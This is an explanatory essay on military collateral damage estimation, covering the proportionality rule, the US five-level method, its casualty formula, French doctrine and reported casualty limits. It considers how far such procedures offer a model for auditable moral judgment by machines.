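# Collateral damage estimation as a model for auditable moral judgment by machines

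## What collateral damage estimation is and the legal rule it serves

Collateral damage estimation is the procedure by which an armed force predicts, before a strike, the harm to civilians and civilian objects such as homes, schools and power lines. Planners use the prediction to choose a weapon and determine how senior the approving commander must be. The commander also considers it when judging whether the strike complies with the law of war's proportionality rule, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The American version is the best known to outsiders, but French forces have their own manual, *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from their joint doctrine centre, CICDE.

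Suppose an air force wants to destroy a warehouse that it believes holds enemy rockets, and an apartment building stands forty metres away. American planners would have to answer five questions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). Do they have positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the warehouse is a lawful military target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Could another weapon, or another way of using the same one, spare them and still destroy the rockets? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably injure or kill? Is that harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

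The casualty estimate is the number of civilians a strike is expected to kill or injure. The question of whether those casualties would be excessive comes almost word for word from a treaty and has no numerical answer.

### The proportionality rule

The treaty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause "incidental" civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian property, or a combination of these, and if that harm would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. Article 57(2) turns the ban into duties for the people who plan or decide on attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. They must also refrain from any attack whose expected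 harm would be excessive, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. A strike can therefore be unlawful even before anyone weighs the expected harm against the military advantage. If a smaller bomb would plainly achieve the same result with no added drawback, using the larger one breaks the duty of precaution even if the deaths would not count as excessive.

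By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The rule still binds both. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards it as customary law, which applies in civil wars as well as wars between states, according to Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about twenty experts, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*. The American instruction of 2009 also restates the rule as binding law.

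The rule's terms determine which harm counts. "Incidental" harm is harm to people or things that the attacker is not aiming at. Aiming at civilians is unlawful whatever the gain, so the proportionality question arises only if the target is lawful. "Expected" harm is harm that an attacker can foresee. The experts spent a whole session on how far that extends, for example whether it includes later deaths at a hospital that loses power because of a strike. A casualty estimate covers less harm than the rule does, because it counts dead and injured people but not damaged homes.

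"Concrete and direct military advantage" is the gain that the attacker anticipates. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Gisel quotes, takes the phrase to mean a gain that is "substantial and relatively close", which excludes gains that are barely perceptible or appear only in the long term. Purely political, economic or psychological benefits do not count, so a commander may not treat lower civilian morale as a military advantage. Ten states declared on ratifying that they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not the advantage of its isolated parts. The usual illustration is the Allied bombing of bridges and fuel dumps in the Pas de Calais in 1944. Its main purpose was to make the Germans expect the invasion there instead of in Normandy, so judging each bridge separately would have missed most of the gain.

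The protocol does not define "excessive", but some cases are clear. Israel's High Court of Justice gave the example of a sniper firing from a porch. Shooting back is proportionate even if a bystander may be hit, but bombing the building from the air and harming scores of residents and passers-by is not. Less clear cases require comparing "unlike quantities and values", as the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor put it, and lawyers dispute whether anyone can measure how these compare. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher threshold for a war crime, requiring the harm to be *clearly* excessive.

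### Judging by what the attacker could have known

The words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to a prediction made at the time of the decision, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach. When they ratified the protocol, a dozen states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, stated that commanders have to decide on the information available to them at the time and that reviewers should not judge them with hindsight.

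Gisel cites the Israeli boarding of a ship bound for Gaza, in which ten civilians died. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court examined the boarding and concluded that it had not been disproportionate. They thought the Israeli forces probably saw stopping the ship as essential to their blockade and expected some civilian casualties, but not ten deaths.

The standard should also apply when an attack does less harm than expected. A commander who expects forty deaths, orders the strike for a trivial gain and finds that the residents happened to be away has still broken the rule. Courts seem less comfortable applying the standard this way. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial judges held that shelling the apartment of an enemy leader, Martić, had been disproportionate because the chance of hitting him was very slight and the shells put many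 civilians in the area at significant risk. The appeals judges overturned the judgment. On this point, they fairly objected that the trial judges had made no concrete assessment of the military advantage, but they also objected that there were no findings on the resulting damage or casualties. The second objection seems irrelevant if the test is what the attacker expected.

The standard also does not excuse a commander who did not look for information, because it covers whatever was *reasonably* available, and Article 57 adds the duty to verify the target. So anyone who reviews a strike needs to know what the commander knew, could have found out and expected, as well as what the strike destroyed and whom it killed. But armed forces do not make public the facts that a commander had at the time, as the foreword to the experts' report points out.

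### Estimating harm and weighing it

In the warehouse example, an analyst estimates four civilian casualties, and two officers accept that figure. They also agree that the bomb will almost certainly destroy the rockets, but they disagree about whether four civilian casualties are too many for one store of rockets.

If investigators later find nine casualties rather than the estimated four, the analyst may have had an old count of the residents, the bomb may have drifted, or it may have been bad luck. The casualty count helps test the prediction of how much harm was likely, but it can't settle which officer was right about whether four expected casualties were excessive, because that is a value judgment.

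A single strike is a weak test even of the prediction, but over hundreds of strikes an examiner can see whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. Defense Daily reported a suggestion that recalibrating the process could fix the error if the United States systematically underestimates civilian casualties, and that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act. Defense Daily also reported that the Pentagon considers the process rigorous and says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

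The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2009 that the method is "not an exact science" and "does not predict the actual outcome of weapon employment". They had reason for this caution, since the method assumes that weapons work as designed and leaves out people whose presence nobody can foresee, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. But planners still have to estimate how many civilians an attack will injure or kill. If their estimates are too low year after year, that is a problem for commanders even though the omissions were deliberate.

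Assessing military advantage involves predictions about whether the bomb will hit, whether the rockets are there, and whether the enemy will fire less afterwards. Predicting and valuing therefore do not divide neatly between harm and advantage. The prosecutors in the Gotovina trial argued that the advantage is the target's value relative to the likelihood of destroying or neutralising it. A reviewer can, in principle, check such likelihoods.

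Assessing the harm also involves value judgments. A one-in-ten chance of killing twenty people averages out at two deaths (0.1 × 20 = 2), the same as the certainty of killing two. The protocol does not specify whether a commander should treat the two strikes alike, but someone who reports only the average is already treating them as equivalent.

### What "auditable" means

A judgment is auditable when the people who made it left a record that lets an outsider reconstruct it, test its inputs and compare its predictions with what happened. Most moral judgments fall far short of this standard. For example, a person who decides that a lie was justified seldom writes down the expected harm, compares it with a limit and asks a superior to approve the decision.

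Planners of air strikes do something close to that, so their procedure interests people who want machines' moral judgments to be checkable. The procedure has fixed steps, which the Joint Chiefs call "simple and repeatable", and stated inputs. For instance, satellite or aerial images may be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggests that the area has changed. The procedure produces a rating and, for the hardest cases, a number. It has also included a casualty limit above which a strike needed higher approval, although American doctrine dropped that figure in 2018, according to Defense Daily. An identifiable commander has to approve the strike.

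None of this shows how the commander does the weighing. The Joint Chiefs require planners to inform the approving commander of the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measures to reduce the harm, but planners can do this orally, so an outsider may have no written record to review. The commander may also let other factors outweigh the estimate. Gisel mentions a suggestion by legal scholars that the parties to a conflict could keep records of their decisions and release them after some years. This would allow outside review and might show what standard commanders really apply.

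Recent American policy has made such a review less likely. In 2025, the Trump administration ended a civilian protection program begun in 2022, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Pentagon also cut civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

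A machine could play two roles here. The first is to *compute* the judgment: it would take in the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and return an estimate of the harm or even a verdict on whether it is excessive. If a person formally keeps the decision, such a program is a decision-support system. By 2009 the Joint Chiefs had already authorised two software tools for the estimate, and some of the experts at the 2016 meeting wanted technology to help calculate expected harm, as one way to make the assessment more objective.

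Or it could *check* a judgment that a human has made. A program would read the record of the warehouse strike and look for faults: images that were too old, an apartment building missing from the analysis, an approving officer without the authority to approve. None of these checks requires deciding how many lives a store of rockets is worth. But the program would be only as good as the record. If the file lists the apartments as empty when thirty people live there, a program that reads only the file will find no fault. The Joint Chiefs noted in 2009 that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, and an estimate can be correct even when the target is misidentified.

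### Where the American method came from

The 2009 instruction combined and replaced two documents from 2007. One was a manual for estimating damage and casualties from conventional weapons, and the other was a policy on the no-strike list, the database of protected places that forces may not attack unless their status changes. The instruction also added standards for training analysts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new versions in 2012 and December 2015. The 2015 version, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, drew on lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State. It required commanders to apply the method when they evaluate proportionality, and it reworded the question about positive identification because identifying the target is not primarily the estimating analyst's job.

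The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) syllabus for the five-day course that qualifies analysts cites a later version, dated 9 April 2018, which Defense Daily reports is classified. The public therefore knows the method mostly from the 2009 and 2015 texts and from 47 briefing slides that the government released to the American Civil Liberties Union under the Freedom of Information Act. Manes (2010) submitted the slides to a federal court in *Declaration of Jonathan Manes*, during a lawsuit over targeted killing.

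## How the American method produces a casualty estimate

The instructions of 2009 and 2015 describe a five-level procedure that an analyst can carry out with overhead images, a set of tables and a calculator. At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws an area of danger around the target and looks for civilians and civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the strike rates "low" and the analysis normally stops. If there are some, the strike rates "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, which uses more specific information and puts tighter restrictions on the attack. The analyst estimates the number of casualties only at Level 5, so a strike that rates low before then usually has no casualty estimate.

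The levels work through the five questions that planners have to answer. At Level 1, the analyst confirms that the target is lawful and finds out what lies near it. At Levels 2 to 4, the analyst assesses whether a different weapon or method of attack would spare what is nearby. Level 5 covers the number of casualties and who must approve the strike. The last of the five questions covers both whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff repeat only the second part in their 2009 and 2015 descriptions of Level 5, and the procedure has no step for judging whether the harm is excessive.

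### The hazard area

The analyst draws the area of danger, called the hazard area, using a radius from a table. The analyst measures this radius from the aimpoint, or from the edge of the target if planners have not yet chosen an aimpoint. The strike rates low if the nearest civilian building is at least that far away, and high if it is closer.

The radius allows for how far an explosion's effects reach and for the chance that the explosion happens in the wrong place, because of either delivery error or target-location error. Delivery error is the distance by which a weapon misses its coordinates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff express it as the radius of a circle around the aimpoint in which 90% of weapons should land. Target-location error is the distance between the coordinates and the target's true position. They express it as the radius of a circle around the coordinates that contains the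 target 90% of the time.

The tables combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

total error = √(delivery error² + target-location error²)

Suppose the delivery error is 6 metres and the target-location error is 8 metres (both figures are invented). The total is √(36 + 64) = 10 metres, less than the simple sum of 14, because the two errors are seldom both large and in the same direction. The formula is exact if the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and spread equally in every direction. If they share a cause, it can understate the total. It also covers only ordinary inaccuracy, not a guidance failure or an analyst's choice of the wrong building.

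The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, a military body that studies weapons' effects, publishes the radii. It bases them on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. The group rounds the radii up and, for guided weapons, generally assumes the least accurate guidance system, which makes the radii cautious. But the tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that on flat, open ground the true radius can be significantly larger.

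Some risk remains beyond the edge of the hazard area, so the method sets a limit on it. At Levels 1 to 3, a person standing in the open beyond the edge should have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, a building beyond the edge should suffer less than 1% structural damage from the blast.

If ten people each had a 9% chance of a serious wound, all ten would be under the 10% threshold, but on average about one would be seriously wounded (10 × 0.09 = 0.9). The real risk at the edge of the radius should normally be lower, because the radius already includes an allowance for a miss in their direction. Still, a strike rated low can injure people, and nobody will have written down how many injuries to expect. The threshold is also defined for a person in a summer-weight uniform, whereas the people near a target are civilians, some of them children.

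The Level 4 threshold is harder to interpret because the Joint Chiefs of Staff word it in two ways. In one passage the limit is "less than 1 percent fractional structural damage", which restricts how much of a building the blast may damage. In other passages it is a less than 1 percent *probability* of fractional damage, which restricts the chance of damage. A strike could meet one limit and break the other. To check a Level 4 rating, an outsider would need to know which limit the tables use.

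### From Level 1 to Level 4

Level 1, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the most important and complex part of the method, has eight steps. The analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the target, outlines the target on an image, and confirms that the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) allow the attack. If either confirmation is missing, the process stops. The analyst then checks whether the target also serves civilians, draws the hazard area, and lists the civilian objects and human shields inside it. In the last two steps, the analyst considers whether an attack could release a toxic or radioactive cloud, and whether it could cause wider harm such as flooding or an uncontrollable fire.

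Level 1 uses a single radius large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American arsenal. If the hazard area contains nothing civilian, planners can choose from nearly all of those weapons. A warehouse with an apartment building forty metres away would almost certainly rate high.

At Level 2, the analyst considers guided weapons as a class and uses the largest radius among them. In 2009, Level 2 also had a test for unguided weapons, in which the analyst compared the size of the target with the weapon's likely error. The Joint Chiefs of Staff removed that test in 2015. At Level 3, the analyst looks up the radius for the particular weapon planners have in mind, which is usually smaller than the Level 2 radius.

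Level 4 mainly concerns people in buildings. Planners normally have to arrange the attack so that the ground or the target absorbs the fragments, and the analyst assumes that nearby civilians are indoors. The main danger to them is then blast damage to the building they are in. A sturdy building can withstand a closer explosion than a weak one, so the radius depends on the type of construction. If the analyst cannot tell what a building is made of, they use the table's average value for "unknown".

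Suppose the Level 4 radius for the apartment building is fifty metres, again an invented figure. The building is forty metres from the warehouse, so the strike still rates high and goes on to Level 5. If the radius were thirty-five metres, the strike would rate low and the analyst would not have to estimate casualties.

If the buildings around a target differ in strength, an analyst may base the Level 4 rating on the nearest one or the weakest one, or treat each building separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that using a weaker building can raise the casualty estimate. They require analysts to be consistent, tell the commander their assumptions, and record them in the electronic target folder. Two careful analysts could reach different numbers for the same strike, so a reviewer would want to see that folder.

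Level 4 also has a known gap, because its threshold covers damage to the building but not the debris that a blast throws out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that nobody has characterised the effects of this debris, even though it has proved a significant hazard to civilians in real operations.

Restricting an attack helps protect civilians, but as the restrictions increase from level to level, so does the risk that the attack will fail or that friendly forces will be harmed. A low rating applies only to the weapon and method of use that the analyst assessed, so it no longer holds if the crew changes either.

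Some strikes need a casualty estimate regardless of the results at earlier levels. These include strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as a power station that supplies both an army base and a town. In 2009, analysts had to count everyone inside such a target as a civilian. The 2015 version allows a different count if analysts have more specific intelligence. Analysts also go to Level 5 if an outdoor gathering place, such as a park, is inside the Level 3 hazard area, or if planners cannot avoid a toxic release.

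### The no-strike list as a database

Analysts identify what is near a target by checking the no-strike list and searching recent images for anything missing from it. The American list is a set of records in a military intelligence database called the Modernized Integrated Database. Each record gives a place's name, identification number, location, how its coordinates were obtained, and a five-digit code for its function. The code for a hospital is 43410, and the code for a mosque is 77612. A regional command can produce a basic list for a country by searching the database for these codes.

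The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected places into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive one, includes embassies, hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps, prisons, dams and plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II includes homes, markets, parks, banks, food stores and most power stations. The codes that every command must include in its list come mostly from Category I, so an ordinary apartment building may not be on the list. Analysts still count it in the estimate, because they may disregard a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a building without a roof.

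The Defense Intelligence Agency has to check the database for inaccurate city-centre coordinates, several records for one place, names with the wrong identification numbers, and wrong codes. Some sources of coordinates are too inaccurate for the software that draws hazard areas. Coverage is also likely to be uneven. When commanders must set priorities among urban areas and have no target list or special area to guide them, national capitals come first, followed by regional capitals and large cities. Places with fewer than 20,000 people come last, so a clinic in a small town may go a long time without an accurate record.

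A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Normally, the regional commander or a delegate must take it off the list before a strike, and the command must record the date, time and reason. A reviewer can use that record to ask what someone knew about a school on the day it became a target. But troops who come under fire from a school do not have to change the list first. Planners who have confirmed that the enemy is using it and need to strike quickly do not have to either, so the record may be least complete for the most rushed decisions.

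### Level 5: calculating the casualties

At Level 5, the analyst makes a calculation for each building or outdoor place that the hazard area touches:

casualties = (floor area × share affected ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The floor area, in square feet, is the building's length times its width times the number of floors. The share affected is the proportion of the building inside the hazard area, which the analyst estimates in steps of 5%. The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a population density table. The casualty factor, either 1.0 or 0.25, is the share of people in the affected part whom the analyst counts as casualties.

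The choice between 1.0 and 0.25 depends mainly on how close the building is. The analyst halves the hazard radius, which divides the hazard area into an inner circle and an outer ring. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner circle and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer ring. The factor is always 1.0 for people outdoors and people inside a dual-use target.

Take an invented strike that affects a house and an apartment block at night.

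| Building | Floor area (sq ft) | Share affected | People per 1,000 sq ft | Casualty factor | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2,400 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Apartment block | 12,000 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Total | | | | | 9.3 |

Half of the house is 1,200 square feet, so the calculation is 1.2 × 4 × 1.0 = 4.8. A quarter of the apartment block is 3,000 square feet, which gives 3 × 6 × 0.25 = 4.5. The total is 9.3, which the analyst rounds up and reports as 10.

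If half the residents are out during the day, both densities halve, the total falls to 4.65, and the analyst reports 5. The method requires separate estimates for day, night and "episodic" events such as religious holidays. Before rounding, the analyst also adds any human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies predict from toxic clouds or floods.

At Level 5, the analyst compares the results with the casualty limit, above which a strike needs higher approval. With a limit of seven, the invented strike would rate low only with the restriction "Day attack only". A low rating at this level can mean that the analyst expects several casualties, but no more than the limit, whereas at Levels 1 to 4 it means that the analyst found nothing civilian in the hazard area.

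Small differences can change the estimate a lot. If one corner of the apartment block lay just inside the inner circle, the share affected might still be 25%, but the casualty factor would rise from 0.25 to 1.0. The block would then add 18 casualties instead of 4.5, and the reported total would jump from 10 to 23, even though the real danger does not quadruple when a building is a metre closer. The estimate jumps because the method has only two casualty factors, which make the calculation easy to do and repeat.

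It is also unclear whether the formula produces an upper figure or an average. The Joint Chiefs of Staff base the densities on "standard maximum" values and round the total up, which suggests a cautious upper figure, but the factor of 0.25 looks more like a rough average. The difference affects how to test the estimates, because an estimate of 10 should usually exceed the real number of casualties if it is an upper figure, but should often fall short if it is an average.

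The estimate does not separate deaths from injuries, so an estimate of 10 could mean ten deaths or ten injuries. It is also a single number with no range. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognise that it can look more certain than it is, and they warn against ever portraying it as a precise "casualty count".

### What analysts measure, look up and judge

The arithmetic is simple, so the quality of the estimate depends on its inputs. Analysts measure some, look up others in tables or rules, and judge the rest.

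| Input | How the analyst gets it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the building | Measures it on an image | The coordinates are imprecise |
| Length, width and number of floors | Measures and counts | Floors are hard to count from above |
| Hazard radius | Looks it up by weapon and, at Level 4, type of building | The ground differs from what the table assumes |
| People per 1,000 square feet | Looks it up by use of the building and time of day | Residents have fled, or other families have moved in |
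| Casualty factor | Applies a fixed rule | The rule has only two values |
| Use of the building | Judges from images, the database and intelligence | A home looks like a workshop |
| Type of construction | Judges from images and intelligence | A weak building looks sturdy |
| Share affected | Judges in steps of 5% | A small error matters in a large building |
| Status of human shields | Judges from intelligence | Willing and unwilling people look alike |

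The figures an analyst looks up can depend on judgment. The density table has separate rows for apartment buildings, schools, hospitals, restaurants, warehouses and other uses. It has three rows for single-family homes, based on whether the home is in a town or a village and on the residents' social class. If an analyst mistakes a home for a warehouse, the calculation will use the density of a warehouse, and the later arithmetic will not reveal the mistake.

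Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the density tables for the regional commands. The released instruction contains only the blank form, so outsiders cannot see how many people the military assumes live in an apartment building in Mosul or Kandahar. Analysts may replace a figure from the table if they have better local knowledge, such as observations of when people come and go. They must note the change on the graphic that accompanies the estimate, and the refined figure is valid only while they keep those observations up to date.

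Counting human shields requires a legal judgment as well as a factual one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff regard civilians who deliberately shield a target as participants in the fighting, and analysts leave them out of the estimate. Analysts count people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into shielding the target, and people whose status they do not know. Two estimates for the same crowd could differ because the analysts disagree about why people came.

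Since 2015, extending the 90-day limit on the age of images to 180 days has required a waiver from the commander of the joint force or a formal representative. But if an analyst has no image less than 90 days old, the instruction still allows an estimate, provided the analyst explains the added risk to the commander. Even a recent image is much better evidence about buildings than about people. It can show that an apartment block is still standing, but not that three displaced families moved in last week.

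### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff openly list what the method does not cover, including passers-by whom planners cannot foresee. At Level 5, however, planners must count people they have reason to expect outdoors, such as those in rush-hour traffic or at a football match or parade.

The method also assumes that weapons work properly and that crews use them as planned. It assumes that a weapon will be about as accurate against a moving target as against a fixed one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to leave a suitable margin, because nobody can know exactly where a moving vehicle will be when the weapon arrives.

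The estimate also leaves out secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off something else, such as ammunition or fuel. The 2009 list of exclusions does not mention them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added them to the list in 2015, explaining that nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage. This is a serious gap in the warehouse example, because the warehouse is being attacked for the rockets it holds, and those rockets might kill more of the neighbours than the bomb does. The commander should still keep that danger in mind.

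The method does not cover some weapons, and covers others only in part. Troops do not need an estimate for weapons fired directly at a target, such as tank guns and machine guns, or for aircraft guns up to 105 millimetres. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the danger from these weapons comes from where the rounds land rather than from the force of each explosion. The proportionality rule still applies to these weapons. The method does not assess cluster munitions beyond Level 3, because they are more likely to leave unexploded munitions behind and planners have few ways to reduce the danger. It also stops at Level 3 for some long-range artillery shells, because they are much less accurate. Nuclear weapons and cyber operations need other methods.

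A quicker "field" estimate, for urgent situations, typically comes from aircrew, a forward observer or the person directing air strikes from the ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it a "degraded mode" that increases the risk. It is typically a spoken judgment, and Level 4 analysis is usually not allowed. Someone in the approval chain should be a certified analyst, and someone should document the estimate for later review.

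The estimate leaves out passers-by and secondary explosions, which can only add casualties, and malfunctions, which sometimes do. These omissions can make the estimate too low, while rounding up and assuming crowded buildings raise it. The instructions give no evidence on whether these effects cancel out, so the estimate may still be too low despite the cautious assumptions.

### The French version

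The French doctrine of 2014 has the same five levels, and CICDE calls it "totally interoperable" with the American and NATO method. The French doctrine also leaves out civilians who appear suddenly. At Level 2, it compares the size of the target with the precision of the weapon, as the American version of 2009 does. It describes the logic in a few pages and gives no casualty formula.

The two countries differ mainly in how they describe risk. The French defence staff sets an acceptable risk to civilians, for example 0.1%, 1% or 10%. It can change this figure from one theatre of operations to another, but the figure stays constant from Level 1 to Level 4. As civilians get closer to the aimpoint, planners must restrict the attack enough to keep the risk the same. The American instructions have fixed thresholds and describe the risk as rising, from the "lowest probability" of civilian harm at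 Level 1 to a "slightly elevated" risk for guided weapons at Level 4.

The French description makes it easier to see that the threshold is a choice. If the defence staff lowered the acceptable risk from 10% to 0.1%, hazard areas would grow and more strikes would reach Level 5, even with the same weapons and buildings. The American threshold is also a choice, but this is less obvious when the number is in a technical table.

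French doctrine also requires a more senior decision-maker at each higher level. CICDE warns that an authority who fails to follow the procedure could face severe military or criminal penalties, but it also stresses that the estimate neither authorises nor forbids a strike. In both countries, a commander can follow every step correctly and still make an unlawful decision about what the result justifies.

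### The version in force

The published instructions are out of date. The Joint Targeting School in Virginia trains American analysts, and its *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a newer version, CJCSI 3160.01E of 31 July 2024, as the source of the school's training duties.

The outline of the method has survived. Students still learn five levels, from "initial analysis" to "casualty analysis", fill in a casualty worksheet and look up hazard radii in tables. The course lasts five days and includes 28 practical exercises. The longest lecture, at three hours, covers Level 5. Students must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either has to repeat the whole course.

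Analysts still learn to do the work without full automation. In the practical exam, students get 105 minutes with a calculator or 90 with an electronic worksheet. The Joint Targeting School introduces automated estimation only after the exams, in a one-hour lesson that does not count towards qualification. It explains that some schools have limited software. A qualified analyst should therefore be able to reproduce a result by hand, though the training does not show how much analysts rely on software at work.

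Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same teaching materials, as does a NATO school in Britain. These schools may change little more than the lesson labels and the welcome briefing. The French school is at the national targeting centre, which also produced the French doctrine. A weakness in the American method could therefore affect several countries' estimates.

The syllabus does not give the risk thresholds, the casualty factors or the list of exclusions, so we cannot tell from it whether they are the same as in 2015. Students need a secret clearance. The hazard-radius tables are password-protected on the Pentagon's secret network, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An outsider with a completed worksheet could repeat the arithmetic in a few minutes, but would also need the tables to check whether the analyst started with the right radius and number of residents.

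## Casualty limits and who may approve a strike

After an analyst estimates the casualties, the casualty limit determines who may approve the strike. Under the American instruction of 2015, if the estimate is at or below the limit, the local commander authorised by the rules of engagement decides. If the estimate is above the limit, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike, unless they have delegated that power.

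With a limit of 5 casualties, the local commander could approve the hypothetical strike near the house and the apartment block by day, when the estimate was 5. At night, when the estimate was 10, the commander would need approval from higher in the chain of command. Waiting for daylight would avoid the delay of seeking that approval and, in this example, halve the expected casualties.

The method has no fixed casualty limit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff left it to the Secretary of Defense or the President to set one for each operation, and let regional commanders set their own if neither did. A local commander could therefore approve a strike in one war that would need approval from Washington in another, even if the estimated casualties were the same.

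A strike can also be referred to Washington for reasons other than the casualty estimate. The Pentagon has a "sensitive target" review for strikes that could have serious political consequences or cause other serious harm. For example, a strike needs this review if its effects might cross a national border, even if the analyst expects no casualties.

### What the approver and the lawyer do

Analysts condense each request into a short summary for the approver, which gives the level and rating, the type of weapon, any restrictions on its use, and the casualty estimates for day, night and special events. According to the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of slides that the government released to the American Civil Liberties Union, someone then briefs the commander, who approves or rejects the strike, and staff pass the approval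 on to everyone involved. The slides do not include a step in which the commander writes down why the harm is acceptable.

A military lawyer advises the commander but does not make the decision. In the American process, lawyers review a target when planners nominate it. Urgent targets get a much faster review, as General Stanley McChrystal explained in remarks that appear in Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, a study of the 2003 bombing of Iraq.

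In practice, a lawyer's advice can stop a strike. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran the operations cell for Predator drones on the first night of the war in Afghanistan, told Defense Daily that his team watched the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walk to a car with four other people. A lawyer at Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, said that the four were civilians and that the general in charge could not shoot. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and a few months later Central Command held a conference to set casualty limits in advance. But a casualty limit could not have settled that night's argument, which was mainly about who the four people were.

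British records show more of what an approver sees. In April 2003, British forces wanted to bomb houses in Basra where they expected to find General Ali Hassan al-Majid, who was coordinating Iraqi resistance in the south. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, analysts estimated that the strike would cause 39 civilian casualties by day or 51 by night. Both figures were above 30, so the request went to the senior British commander for the war, Air Marshal Brian Burridge, and then to the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon. Burridge advised that the expected casualties "would not be excessive" in relation to the military advantage, and Hoon agreed.

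Burridge restated the legal test and said the attack passed it. In the passage the inquiry quotes, he did not explain why 39 or 51 casualties were acceptable, or how many would have been too many. The estimate also left out anyone inside the targeted houses. An outsider can confirm from these records that the request reached the right people, but not that they weighed it well.

The review did change the strike, however. Central Command agreed to it on the condition that the aircraft use only 500-pound bombs instead of a mix of 500-pound and 1,000-pound bombs. Al-Majid apparently escaped. Two of the seven bombs missed, and British officials suspected that those two killed ten members of a neighbouring family.

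### Limits in particular wars

Governments seldom publish their casualty limits, so most known figures come from former officials, investigators and journalists. For Gaza, the main source is the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), for which reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials.

| Campaign | Reported limit per strike | Who approved strikes above it | Source |
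|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | US Secretary of Defense; British defence secretary | Human Rights Watch; Iraq Inquiry |
| Iraq and Syria, against Islamic State, until late 2016 | Zero for most targets | More senior commanders, up to the President | Defense Daily |
| Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | 20 | Senior generals, sometimes political leaders | Kingsley |
| Gaza, from November 2023 | Half the earlier figure for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat | Not reported | Kingsley |

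These numbers are not directly comparable. American casualty estimates include injuries, whereas Kingsley describes the Israeli limit sometimes as a number of deaths and sometimes as a number of people in danger. A strike that gives each of twenty people a 50% chance of dying endangers twenty but kills ten on average.

Sources disagree about how many expected civilian deaths required a strike in Iraq to go to a higher authority. Human Rights Watch and the Iraq Inquiry both describe the threshold as *more than* 30. But Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon, recalled that 29 was "not a problem" and that 30 had to go to the President or the Secretary of Defense, according to Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing …*. Senator John Kerry put the threshold at 50 in a question reprinted in Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths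 Are Acceptable* (2009). A reviewer would need to see the original order to judge whether a local commander had the authority to approve a strike with an estimate of exactly 30.

In Iraq, superiors may have approved strikes almost automatically. A general cited by Business Insider reported that commanders had asked for approval at least fifty times and had never been refused. But planners may have dropped or changed the worst strikes before requesting approval. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners had thrown out many aimpoints and reduced the danger at others. They briefed President Bush on between 24 and 28 targets with high estimates, and aircraft hit twenty of them.

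For Afghanistan, the approval rules are clearer than the casualty limits. The 2009 slides show that American aircraft operated under American rules of engagement, while allied aircraft operated under other rules. The choice of aircraft could therefore change who had to approve a strike on the same house.

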